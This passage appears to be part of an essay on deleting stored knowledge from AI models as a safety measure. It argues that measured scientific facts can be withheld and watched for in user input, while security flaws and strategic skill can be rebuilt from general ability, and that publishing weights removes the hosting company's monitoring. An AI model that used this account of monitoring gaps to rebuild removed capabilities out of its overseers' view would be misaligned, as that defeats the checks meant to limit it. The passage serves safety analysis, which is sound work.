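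This reply is strongest when the missing knowledge has to come from outside the model. Many facts in experimental science come from measurements, and a model can't deduce them from general principles however well it reasons. If a user has to supply these facts, a monitor can look for them in the user's input.

Deleting stored knowledge gives weaker protection when the model can work out the answer from ordinary material. A request to look for errors in a program isn't suspicious, but a model with strong general programming ability might find a security flaw this way without any stored knowledge of security. A company that hosts the model could still monitor its reasoning and answers. If the weights were published, the only remaining protection would be that the model takes longer and makes mistakes when it has to work everything out afresh.

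Strategic skill is the hardest to remove because it consists largely of the same abilities a model would use to rebuild it. A model that can plan several steps ahead and predict how people will react can work out a strategy for a situation it has never read about. Preventing this would mean weakening its planning or its understanding of people, and most users would notice either loss.
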